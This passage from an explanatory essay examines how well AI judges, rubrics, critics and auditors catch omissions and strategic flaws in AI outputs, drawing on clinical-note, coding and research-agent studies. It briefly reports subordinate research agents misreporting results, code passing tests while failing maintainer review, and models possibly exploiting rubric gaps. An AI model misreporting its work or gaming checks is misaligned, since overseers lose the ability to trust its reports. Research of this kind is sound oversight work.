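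The obvious remedies helped little. The company's own judge was told that omissions are not errors, and deleting this instruction did not improve its paired discrimination (0.518 before, 0.505 after). Telling it to report significant omissions raised the figure to 0.556. Asking eight times instead of once added an average of 0.036. The researchers also used GEPA, an optimiser in which one model reads about a judge's mistakes and rewrites the judge's prompt. The best new prompt for a whole-note judge gained 7.3 points on the consultations used to select it and 0.4 on unseen consultations.

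These results partly reflect running the model without reasoning. With reasoning on, the score for a plain request to check the note for errors and omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670 on a smaller held-out set. A stronger judge can also catch some omissions with the same plain request. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with minimal reasoning, caught 19.9 percent of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1 percent. But it scored 0.683 on omissions, compared with 0.961 on added or altered content. More reasoning improved GPT-5.4 on both kinds of error but did not close the gap between them.

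### A missing allergy

One of the flawed notes lacked the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. A later doctor who relied on the note could prescribe it. The strongest of the eight judges passed the note in all three runs. The researchers' alternative is a pipeline that replaces the judge's single question with a series of steps:

1. A model reads the transcript alone and lists the clinically important facts, with a supporting quotation for each. A typical list has 39 facts, and here the allergy is one of them.
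2. A second model removes duplicates, unsupported facts and facts that no note would need. It grades each of the others as critical, supporting or peripheral. The grading instructions give a missing drug allergy as an example of a critical error.
3. The judge receives the note and the list, without the grades, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It marks the allergy absent.
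4. A model looks again for every absent fact. It can overturn the verdict only by quoting words that really occur in the note, and for the allergy it finds none.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The flag names the allergy, so a doctor can confirm the omission in seconds.

A physician among the authors examined ten notes on which this pipeline and the strongest whole-note judge disagreed, without knowing which result came from which system. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten, including this one. This is encouraging, but the physician had helped design the pipeline, and the review didn't include any notes on which the two systems agreed.

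About a third of the gain from a simpler version of the pipeline came from the list of facts, and the rest came from asking a closed question about each fact. When the researchers gave the ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. The simpler pipeline, which gives a separate verdict on every fact, reached 0.786. G-Eval, which splits the overall judgement into several broad dimensions and scores each one, reached only 0.568 on the full set. Splitting "Is this note good?" into "Is it complete?" and "Is it accurate?" still leaves the judge with open questions.

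The verdicts then have to become one decision, and there are two easy ways to waste them. Averaging them hides the omission, because one missing fact in 38 barely changes the average. Complete notes contained 95.3 percent of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission 92.9 percent. Flagging a note for any absent fact has the opposite problem. If the judge wrongly marks 1 percent of facts as absent, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 38 checks is

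1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 32 percent.

The simpler pipeline would have flagged 72 percent of the complete notes under this rule. The rule about critical facts avoids both problems. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 20.6 percent of the omissions in the held-out notes, while averaging the same verdicts caught 7.6 percent.

### The pipeline and the single call

The researchers found a single-call alternative by accident. An early run of the optimiser had produced a prompt that instructs the judge to mentally list the important facts in the transcript, check the note for each one, and then check every statement in the note against the transcript. The prompt worked with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the judge flagged 23.0 percent of the notes with omissions and 21.9 percent of the complete ones, so it barely distinguished the two.

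| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Notes flagged when the fact survives as a restatement | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| What the flag consists of | The missing fact and its grade | A score below 10 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

Both methods miss most omissions. The single call finds more, but the pipeline raises fewer false alarms and identifies what to look for. Their prices are not quite comparable, because the single call's detection figures use the majority result of three runs, while its price covers only one. Individual runs of the single call caught 39 to 41 percent of omissions, with false alarms on 6 to 10 percent of complete notes.

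Fox and colleagues regard the two methods as independent evidence that the improvement comes from listing and checking. The evidence is good for the pipeline but weaker for the single call, because the plain request with the same reasoning budget had almost the same paired discrimination (0.670 compared with 0.669). The special prompt's measured advantage was that it gave nearly all complete notes exactly 10, so a score below 10 could be used to flag an omission. The researchers did not test whether the plain request would do the same.

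The pipeline also resembles the procedure that built the test, so it may have had an unfair advantage. The researchers reply that a cruder method, with its own prompts and a different model listing the facts, did about as well on paired discrimination (0.801 on the same notes). The result therefore probably doesn't depend on particular prompts, but both methods and the test still take the transcript as the standard.

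Notes from three commercial scribes were a harder test. The researchers ran both methods on 87 notes in which a panel of models had verified an omission and 174 in which it had found nothing wrong. The pipeline flagged 51.7 percent of the first group and 22.4 percent of the second, while the single call flagged 85.1 and 44.2 percent. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the panel missed, since real notes leave out more than the constructed ones. With a new threshold chosen on these same notes, the single call caught 32.2 percent of the notes with verified omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 5.2 percent. The best ordinary judge caught 29.9 percent, at a rate of 9.8 percent. The single call's advantage over asking directly was therefore smaller on real notes than the constructed test suggests. The pipeline's flags remained informative, and in about three quarters of the notes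 it correctly flagged, a flag seemed to name the omission the panel had verified.

A list of facts that a note should contain is also poor at catching false additions, because an invented symptom does not remove any listed fact. The pipeline's average score distinguished clean notes from notes with added or altered content in only 66 percent of pairs. A clinic that uses the pipeline would need a separate judge for false statements. The single call, which also checks for content that should not be in the note, did not have this weakness.

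### When the fact is still somewhere in the note

Both methods fail when a note's main statement of a fact is missing but a restatement survives elsewhere. For example, an allergy might be missing from the allergy section while the treatment plan says that the doctor chose another antibiotic because of it. The pipeline correctly marks the allergy as present, because its instructions count a fact even if it appears in an unexpected section. The single-call prompt tells the judge not to penalise a note for recording something only once. Neither method has the judge check whether the fact is in the right place, which is necessary to catch this kind of omission.

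Whether this counts as an omission is debatable, since a careful reader of the whole note would still learn about the allergy. Fox and colleagues answer that in 55 of 61 such notes the remaining mention was under a different heading, so a doctor who looked only where the fact belongs would miss it. In 37 of the 61, though, it was in the assessment or the plan, which a later doctor is likely to read. These cases seem less serious than a fact missing from the whole note, and counting the two together makes both methods look somewhat worse than they are.

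The researchers suggest checking each section separately. This would probably help, because "Does the allergy section mention clindamycin?" is again a closed question. Somebody would also have to decide where each fact belongs, including in notes with unusual headings or none.

### How much a missing fact matters

The pipeline raises few alarms because it flags a missing fact only if it has graded that fact critical. When the researchers let supporting facts trigger the alarm too, it caught 59.0 percent of the omissions but also flagged 35.7 percent of the complete notes. Because even a good note leaves out many facts, whoever writes the list has to judge importance as well as presence, and models do not do this consistently without guidance.

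The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two successive models from the same family graded 171 details that a scribe could plausibly get wrong. They agreed on 66 percent, but they used some grades far more often than others, so they would have agreed on about 59 percent by chance. Their kappa was 0.177. Of the 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

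The researchers then wrote grading instructions with examples and a fixed order of questions. An error is critical if a competent doctor would plausibly act differently because of it, or if it removes a safeguard. It is supporting if it only weakens the record, and peripheral otherwise. A grader who can't decide takes the lower grade. With these instructions, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 details.

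As the paper points out, the comparison changes the graders and the details as well as the instructions, so we can't credit the instructions with the whole rise from 0.177 to 0.662. On a matched set closer to the original one, kappa with the instructions was 0.50 to 0.56, so the instructions probably account for much of the improvement, but not all of it.

Agreement also doesn't show that the grades are right. The physician author graded ten facts that had set off the pipeline's alarm, without seeing the model's grades, and called only one critical. After reading the model's reasons, the physician accepted six as critical and thought that all ten mattered at least somewhat. Haste may explain some of the initial disagreement, because the physician had graded 24 facts in under eight minutes. But the revised grades were not independent of the model. A clinic that wanted the alarm to match its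 own doctors' sense of urgency would have to set the boundary itself.

### Scoring a plan against a rubric

The hospital plan has no transcript, so its evaluator would need a rubric. An invented one might have five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Some comparable wards go without sensors | 5 | No |
| The study measures injuries as well as falls | 4 | No |
| The sample is large enough | 2 | Yes |
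| The statistical test suits count data | 2 | Yes |
| The sensor prices are correct | 1 | Yes |

A simple score is

total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria = 5/14 ≈ 36 percent.

With equal weights, the same plan would score 3 out of 5, or 60 percent, which could look like a pass. If whoever wrote the rubric had not thought of comparison wards or injuries, only the last three criteria would be left and the plan would score 100 percent, because an omission lowers the score only when the rubric includes a criterion for it.

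For this reason, developers of some demanding tests ask experts to write the criteria. HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and rubrics written by physicians. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and that models with good average scores remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. A check of the answer's statements could easily miss a question the model should have asked, but a physician who expects the question can make it a criterion.

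*PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can replicate published AI research, shows how much work a thorough rubric takes. Each rubric is a tree that divides a paper's main results into smaller and smaller requirements, each weighted by its importance relative to its neighbours. The rubrics for 20 papers contain 8,316 requirements at the lowest level, an average of about 416 per paper. The team wrote each rubric with an author of the original paper, and each took several weeks even though the research was already finished and described.

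### Can models write the rubrics?

Rubrics would be much cheaper if models could write them, and researchers have several ways of comparing a model's rubric with an expert's. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) uses two measures. Recall is high if the new rubric covers every concern in the original, and precision is high if it adds no others. *RubricRAG* (2026) measures the gap in coverage directly:

share missed = expert criteria that no model criterion matches closely enough / all expert criteria.

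If a model wrote only the last three criteria for the hospital plan, it would miss 40 percent of the criteria but nearly two thirds of the weight. A count of missing criteria should therefore be read alongside their importance. Precision also needs careful interpretation, because a criterion missing from the expert's rubric may be one the expert forgot. Fox and colleagues had human-written fact lists for 30 of their consultations, and in 7 of these the model's list included important facts that the human-written list had left out.

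Another approach compares two rubrics by the scores they produce for the same answers, not by their wording. But if every answer in the sample has a comparison group, a rubric that omits this requirement will produce much the same ranking as one that includes it. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) edits the answers so that they satisfy or violate one of the two rubrics, and then compares the scores. This is a better test for omissions because the edits can create failures that the original sample may lack, just as Fox and colleagues created omissions by removing facts from complete notes.

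Model-written rubrics can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test for AI judges, fell from 55.6 to 42.9 percent when it used simple model-written rubrics. It also reports that, on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, human-written rubrics improved the accuracy of leading models by an average of 27 percent over model-written ones. Both results measure how often the judge reached the right verdict, so the rubrics' fault could be missing criteria, irrelevant ones or bad weights. GPT-4o is also an old model, but the results are still a reason not to assume that any list of criteria is better than an open question.

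Missing criteria can also hide ordinary errors. In an example from *RubricArmor* (2026), a factual error goes unchecked because the rubric lacks an essential criterion. A judge without a rubric might have caught the error. A model trained on such a rubric may learn to exploit the gap.

### What a rival output adds

Someone can produce a rival output by doing the task well, without writing a list of criteria. A person who designs the hospital study from scratch may include comparison wards out of habit, without thinking of them as a criterion.

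Fox and colleagues did not test this, since their judges scored one note at a time. But the models Fu and colleagues tested overlooked deletions even when given both texts. It is therefore probably better for an evaluator to treat the rival as a source, listing its main points and checking the original for each, than to ask what the original lacks.

The main weakness of comparing a plan with a rival plan is that both may have the same gap. Chen and colleagues' pooled lists remained incomplete, so a second attempt by the same system may not add much. A person or a different model seems a better source for the rival plan. Two independent plans will also differ in many matters of taste, which somebody has to separate from real omissions before deciding which plan is better overall.

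### Without a transcript

A transcript makes the list of possible omissions finite and, it seems, easy to write. Fox and colleagues tested their extraction model on consultations with human-written fact lists. Of the 30 lists, 27 passed an audit, and on those the model recovered 646 of 650 facts (99.4 percent) from the transcripts. The model that wrote Chen and colleagues' WordNet keys from its own knowledge did far worse. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but copying facts from a text is clearly easier than thinking of everything that belongs on a list.

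Even in a consultation, comparing the note with the transcript only reveals omissions of things that were said. If the doctor never asked about allergies, the transcript has none for the model to list, and a note that doesn't mention them passes every check against the transcript. Finding this omission requires knowing what a good consultation includes.

A new research programme is in this position throughout. Some criteria are general, such as the need for a comparison group. Others depend on facts outside the plan. An evaluator who thought to read the hospital's incident reports would learn that the serious injuries happen in bathrooms, and could use the reports as a source of criteria. But the most important requirement of a new programme may be an experiment that rules out an explanation nobody has proposed yet. To list that experiment, the evaluator would need much of the insight that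 the programme itself requires. PaperBench could rely on authors who already knew which steps had mattered, but the supervisor of new research has nobody like that to ask.

An AI system could write the list, but then the supervisor has to judge whether the list is complete, which is the original problem again, though perhaps somewhat easier. A page of criteria is shorter than a research plan, several experts can add to it without reading the plan, and a person who could not have designed the study may still recognise that comparison wards belong on the list. None of this helps with a requirement that neither the experts nor the AI system has thought of.

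A partial list can still be worth having. Roughly,

share of important omissions caught = share that the list covers × share of those that the checks detect.

If a list covers half of the important omissions and its checks detect 80 percent of those, it would catch 40 percent of all important omissions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the false alarms and on what the evaluator would have caught anyway, but it may well be for a serious omission in an expensive project. The list also works on outputs that look thorough, because its questions stay the same however persuasive the plan is. Evaluators can also add to the list when they discover new omissions. For example, after one study fails for lack of comparison wards, the hospital can require them in every later plan.

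People may treat the list as complete, as they did with the shortened fault tree. The evaluator can reduce this risk by writing down their own concerns before seeing the rubric, and by reporting which criteria a plan met instead of only a score. Even with both steps, an evaluator of the hospital plan would miss the night rounds unless somebody had already wondered what the nurses would do once they trusted the alarms.

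## Is an output with no findable flaw a good one?

A plan can meet every criterion on a thorough checklist and still be poor, because its quality depends partly on how its components fit together. A critic that examines the components one at a time may find no flaw.

A simplified version of the hospital plan has two components, an intervention and a measure of success. Each can deal with beds (style A) or bathrooms (style B). The invented numbers show how much each combination is worth to the hospital.

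| | Count falls from bed (A) | Count bathroom injuries (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fit bed alarms (A) | 6 | 2 |
| Fit bathroom rails (B) | 2 | 10 |

The mixtures are worth little because each one measures something that its intervention hardly affects. A critic reviewing the AA plan could suggest rails instead of alarms, or counting bathroom injuries instead of falls from bed. Either change alone lowers the value from 6 to 2, so the critic rightly drops both suggestions and finds no fault, even though the BB plan, which makes both changes, is worth 10.

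If quality were the sum of the parts, changing one component would have the same effect whatever the other one was. Each change costs 4 points from AA, so BB would be worth 6 − 4 − 4 = −2. The gap between this prediction and the real value is the interaction between the components:

interaction = BB − AB − BA + AA = 10 − 2 − 2 + 6 = 12.

The interaction appears only when both components change together. No single change improves AA, so it is a local optimum. A critic does better starting from a mixture, but the result can depend on which component it changes. If the plan combines bed alarms with a count of bathroom injuries, changing the measure leads to AA, where the critic gets stuck, while changing the intervention leads to BB.

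With two components, the critic could try changing both. That becomes impractical for larger plans. A plan with 20 components, each in one of two styles, has 20 possible single changes and 190 possible pairs of changes, but more than a million versions in all. A good designer would instead start from the aim of preventing injuries, ask where they happen, and choose an intervention and a measure to match.

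The example does not refute the standard proposed by Saunders and colleagues, which accepts an answer if there is no critique a person would recognise as valid. "Study rails and bathroom injuries instead" is a critique, and the hospital might well agree with it. AA passes only because the critic never considers it. But the critic would have to support this critique with an alternative plan, and judging which of two sound plans is worth more is harder for the evaluator than confirming an error.

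### Code that passes its tests

In software, we can see how often real outputs pass narrow checks but fail a broader one. Automated tests check what the code does, while the maintainers of an open-source project judge each change as a whole when deciding whether to merge it.

METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, compared the two kinds of judgement in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model fixes a real problem reported to an open-source project and an automated grader runs tests on the result. Four maintainers from three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five models. All but 31 had passed the tests. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave the main reason, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

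They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and that the projects had really merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore adjusted the models' results:

adjusted merge rate = share of AI changes that maintainers accept / 0.68.

METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for noise. With this adjustment, a model whose changes are accepted 34 percent of the time has a merge rate of 50 percent. Adjusted merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

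The maintainers' judgments were quite noisy, since they rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. Many of these rejections were probably over small matters, because on average the maintainers rated the human changes 90 percent of the way to being mergeable. Standards may also have changed since the original merges.

METR's adjustment allows for maintainers who reject good changes but not for maintainers who accept bad ones. If they accepted 10 percent of bad changes, a merge rate of 34 percent would mean that only 41 percent of the changes were good, instead of 50 percent. The baseline of 68 percent also has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR left out of its intervals. By a rough calculation, a baseline two standard errors lower would still leave a gap of about 17 points, so the gap seems real, although its size is uncertain.

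The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the change did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor (for instance, it was verbose or ignored the project's standards). The first two are ordinary errors that the tests had missed. Poor quality became relatively more important as models improved. Claude 4 Opus had only slightly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were for code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, so this weakness was not permanent.

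An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, gives more detail on the defects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 harder tasks from two large projects. Each task had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The model passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts and found none that a project could merge as it stood.

| Defect | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
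|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect core functionality | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Four attempts are too few for reliable percentages, but passing the tests did not make the code ready to use. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each attempt that had passed, about a third of the time a maintainer had needed for a whole task.

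Most of these defects are not failures of strategy. Missing tests and documentation are omissions that a presence check could find. Formatting problems are local. The last row would include a change whose whole design is wrong, but it would also include a single confusing line.

A test runs the code and checks the result, while a critic can read the code and object to anything in it, including style and design, so both studies are only indirect evidence about what a critic would miss. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in either study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for 2026 models.

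### Predicting the maintainer's decision

*MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested AI reviewers directly. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every proof is correct. Maintainers can therefore concentrate on whether new material is readable, general enough to be useful, and consistent with the rest of the library.

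The researchers collected 15,895 versions of proposed changes, all of which had passed the library's automated build checks. They labelled a version ready if the maintainers merged it, and not ready if the contributor later revised it or the maintainers never merged it. An AI reviewer saw the code, the library's style guidance, automated diagnostics and the contributor's description, but none of the human discussion. Coding agents could also look through the rest of the library.

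Codex, running GPT-5.4, reviewed 500 ready and 500 unready versions. It recognised 92 percent of the ready ones but only 12 percent of the others. The researchers average the two figures:

balanced accuracy = (92 + 12) / 2 = 52 percent.

A reviewer that approved everything would score 50 percent. The maintainers had merged 460 of the roughly 875 versions that Codex approved, so its approval raised the chance that a version was ready from 50 percent to 53. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, also recognised only 12 percent of the unready versions, but its results are hard to interpret because it failed to return a usable review in 44 percent of cases.

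Codex also scored each version for readiness, and these scores were slightly more informative than its verdicts. A randomly chosen ready version would outscore a randomly chosen unready one about 61 percent of the time. Codex approved versions too readily, and a stricter threshold might make it somewhat more useful.

In the roughly 40 cases where Codex was undecided, it raised concerns about documentation three quarters of the time, but never about how the new code fitted the library's interface. The sample is small, but it is consistent with Codex focusing more on what is visible in the change itself than on how the change fits the library.

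Comparing two versions of the same change did not help smaller models. The researchers paired an early working version with the one the maintainers merged, and checked which got the higher score. Two open models, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, favoured the merged version 51 and 49 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The labels may make the task look harder than it is in practice. If a contributor fixed one small thing after the first working version, that version counts as not ready, even though a supervisor might have been happy with it. Xie and colleagues didn't measure how well human experts would do with the same information. The results don't show that Codex approved hundreds of bad changes, but these reviewers could not have told a supervisor which working changes needed more work.

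Experts can instead write down what they look for. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark of 150 coding tasks from Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote the criteria that a change would have to meet before they would merge it. Some criteria are blockers, and the scoring rule is:

score = 0 if the change fails any blocker, and otherwise the weighted share of criteria that it meets.

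Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the same rule for the updated benchmark. The rule prevents many small strengths from making up for one serious fault. A rubric can also reward combinations. For the simplified hospital plan, an evaluator could start from 2 points, add 4 if the measure matches the intervention, and add another 4 if both concern bathrooms. This would give all four plans the right value, provided the evaluator had already thought of bathrooms.

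In one FrontierCode task, the model has to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. The program behaves the same as if every line used the function. But if a programmer later changes the function to send warnings somewhere else, the remaining lines will still go to the error output. The rubric classifies this as a blocker. The fault is local because a critic could quote the line, but the critic would have to imagine a future change to the program to see why it matters.

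Opus 4.8 scored highest in June 2026, with 51.8 percent on all the tasks and 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest. Cognition designed and ran the benchmark itself. A language model judged whether solutions met the criteria for code quality, so the scores partly depend on how well that model applied the maintainers' standards. Lu and colleagues tried to limit this problem by having each task's author write deliberately bad solutions that might pass and good but unusual ones that might fail.

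### Two research papers, both rejected

A research plan leaves more room for bad strategy than a small code change does. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike what it was given before.

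For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a supply of graphics processors to produce its own paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers found no attempt to hide or misrepresent results in the final papers. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case. The original authors thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

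They still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to badly motivated experiments, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, a lack of original contributions, and writing so dense and hedged that it was hard to tell what mattered. The agents had also asked another AI system to review their drafts, and its final reviews made many of the same points.

| Paper | The original author's objection | The agent's own AI review |
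|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits looked hand-picked | The traits were hand-picked and made the test as easy as possible |
| Personas | One measure was weak and possibly circular | A fixed word list might measure the topic instead of verbosity |
| Personas | The training data were small and poorly justified | The finding followed almost by definition from the training data |
| Unfamiliar data | A few failed methods do not show that no method can work | Failures of six hand-designed statistics do not settle the question |
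| Unfamiliar data | The paper added little to earlier work | The result largely confirmed what researchers already believed |

This is partly encouraging for assisted evaluation, because an AI critic found the faults, including some that concerned the value of the whole paper. But its reviews listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. A human supervisor who didn't know the field might do the same.

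The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which can answer a criticism without improving the research. If an agent claims that no method can detect unfamiliar data, a critic can object that it tried only six statistics. Once the agent claims only that those six failed, the objection no longer applies, but the experiment is as weak as before. David Africa, one of the original authors, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

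The agents probably needed new approaches, which would have meant changing the hypothesis, data and experiments together. As in the AA plan, small repairs were not enough. The agent working on unfamiliar data had rejected six approaches within 14 hours and did not revise its solution in the remaining 110. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. The researchers disagree about whether the cause was poor judgement, a lack of creativity or fixation on early conclusions. The instructions also required a paper, so the agents could not simply report that they had failed.

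The agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting a draft. This doesn't show that it judged the papers well as a whole, since, as Kirgis and colleagues note, a reviewer that rejects everything would have produced the same result. The reviewer was also too generous, mostly returning a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight. AI reviewers may miss the same flaws, so agreement among several of them can be weaker evidence than it seems.

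Two papers are too few to establish how often this happens. The human reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly. The researchers repeated the study of unfamiliar data with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program. The earlier agents had relied mainly on artificial datasets. The new agent found a real one, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution.

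The human verdicts are still unusually informative because the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Nobody could give such a verdict on a research plan that was beyond every human expert.

*Beyond Final Scores*, by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), covers more models but uses narrower tasks. Seven models tried to improve existing programs and models on 36 tasks, and an automatic grader scored the results. The models were good at turning ideas into working changes, with average scores of 0.88 to 0.97. They scored 0.47 to 0.61 for choosing promising directions, but the two scales measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that the models were worse at choosing directions than at carrying them out.

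The researchers also used AI judges to assess the best solution from each model on each task, and only 3 of the 252 solutions qualified as novel. A solution doesn't have to be novel to be good, especially when the task is to make a program faster. Reusing experience from earlier attempts usually helped the agents, but it could also carry forward false conclusions or keep them at a local optimum.

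### Critics that ask about strategy

Defenders of assisted evaluation can reply that a critique may address an output as a whole. For example, "You are studying the wrong thing" is a critique, and a person who knows the hospital's aims can assess it. The original authors' objections to the two research papers were also short, and several could be checked against the papers. A developer could therefore tell a critic to question the aim and look for better alternatives, as well as find errors.

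This reply is right in principle. The AA plan defeats a critic that considers single changes, but not every possible critic. It is still unclear how reliably a critic can find strategic faults and whether it can tell them from mere preferences.

Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, describe a research system with a critic of this kind. The system plans and runs computer simulations of materials, then writes up the results. A separate AI agent, the auditor, receives the original objective, the current goal and plan, the recent actions and the evidence so far. It makes five checks:

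1. Does the current goal still serve the original objective, and was there a good reason for any change?
2. Does the proposed work help answer an open scientific question, or is it interesting but strategically irrelevant?
3. Did the agent follow the approved plan, or did it take shortcuts or silently drop tasks?
4. Do reproducible calculations support the claims, and has the agent ignored contrary results?
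5. Has the agent kept its guesses separate from its conclusions?

The auditor can let the work continue, request a missing test, call for a new plan, question the goal, reject a claim, return to an earlier stage or ask a person to decide. Events such as a completed milestone, a large computing expense or an attempt to finish can trigger an audit. The system also periodically recalculates key results with different software.

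The check for dropped tasks is fairly easy to turn into closed questions because the approved plan lists what the agent should have done, much as a transcript shows what a clinical note should cover. The check for irrelevant work takes more judgement, since the auditor has to decide whether an activity would help answer the question. In the hospital example, an auditor given the original aim of reducing injuries might notice that the plan counted only falls.

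The main evidence that the auditor works comes from a study of copper–zinc catalysts, which manufacturers use to make methanol. The draft paper's central claim was that the shape of the copper surface determines whether formate, a molecule involved in the reaction, attracts zinc to the surface or drives it away. The two simulations behind this claim differed in both the surface and the density of formate. After the auditor pointed this out, the system ran more simulations, which showed that sparse formate attracts zinc to both surfaces and that denser formate reverses the effect on one of them. The original claim was wrong, and the system withdrew it.

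This was a serious fault in the paper's main argument, so the auditor did more than correct details. However, the fault was a missing control, like the missing comparison wards in the hospital plan, and finding it doesn't show that the auditor can recognise a poor research strategy.

The researchers also ran two small tests. In the first, the full system correctly judged four sound cases and four with planted flaws, while the same language model without tools approved none of the sound cases and caught two of the flawed ones. In the second, a record of lessons from past failures raised the number of real flaws found from 10 to 15 out of 16. Neither test isolates the check for strategically irrelevant work or the check for dropped tasks, and the paper doesn't report how many of the flaws were strategic.

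People also helped steer the catalyst study. Their 16 interventions included two changes of direction and nine decisions at important points. One of those decisions moved computing time from a low-priority calculation to the formate simulations that overturned the main claim. Fei and colleagues report only one complete run, so it is unclear how well the auditor would have kept the work on course without this help.

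A better test would give the auditor some plans that are locally sound but strategically weak, like AA, and others that are better than the obvious alternative. The second group would expose an auditor that always recommends a new strategy.

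## Can evaluators tell which of two sound outputs is worth more?

An evaluator who has ruled out errors still has to decide how much the work is worth. The hospital plans AA (bed alarms and falls from bed) and BB (bathroom rails and bathroom injuries) can both be free of mistakes, yet BB is worth far more. One way to look for such a difference is pairwise comparison, in which an evaluator sees both outputs and picks the better one. Developers use this method to collect much of the human feedback for training models.

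### Turning preferences into scores

The usual method for turning such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every output a positive number, its strength, and assumes that

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

Suppose evaluators prefer BB to AA 80 percent of the time, and AA to a third plan, C, 60 percent of the time. If C has a strength of 1, AA has a strength of 1.5, because 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 60 percent, and BB has a strength of 6, because 6/(6 + 1.5) = 80 percent. The model predicts that evaluators would prefer BB to C about 86 percent of the time, because 6/(6 + 1) ≈ 86 percent, even if nobody has compared the two.

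Comparing two plans can be easier than listing their faults, because the evaluator doesn't have to say what is wrong with either one or decide what a 7 out of 10 means. Comparing them can also reveal an omission, such as the bathrooms missing from AA. And because the evaluator judges each plan as a whole, the choice can reflect how well each plan's parts fit together.

But the formula uses only the ratio between strengths. If all three strengths were ten times as large, every prediction would stay the same, so the scores can't show whether the plans are all excellent or all useless. To find that out, the hospital would need to include an option of known value, such as doing nothing.

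The strengths also measure how consistently evaluators prefer one output, which may have little to do with how much more it is worth. If everyone notices that one plan has neater tables, its strength will be far higher. If BB would prevent ten times as many injuries but evaluators don't realise it, the two plans may get equal strengths.

### Finished work from 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied pairwise comparison to a wide range of professional work. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

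For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled products made by people and by models, and explained their choices. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, with 47.6 percent of its products judged at least as good as the human one. Those models are more than a year old, but agreement among the graders, which the study also measured, is less likely to have changed.

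Pairs of experts agreed 71 percent of the time. OpenAI also trained a model to imitate their choices, and it agreed with them 66 percent of the time. To get a rough idea of what this means, suppose that one product really is better and that each expert independently picks it with probability p. Then

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²,

and 71 percent agreement implies that each expert is right about 82 percent of the time. By the same reasoning, the automated grader is right about 75 percent of the time. This ignores ties, and it overstates accuracy if the experts share a bias, such as a weakness for attractive slides.

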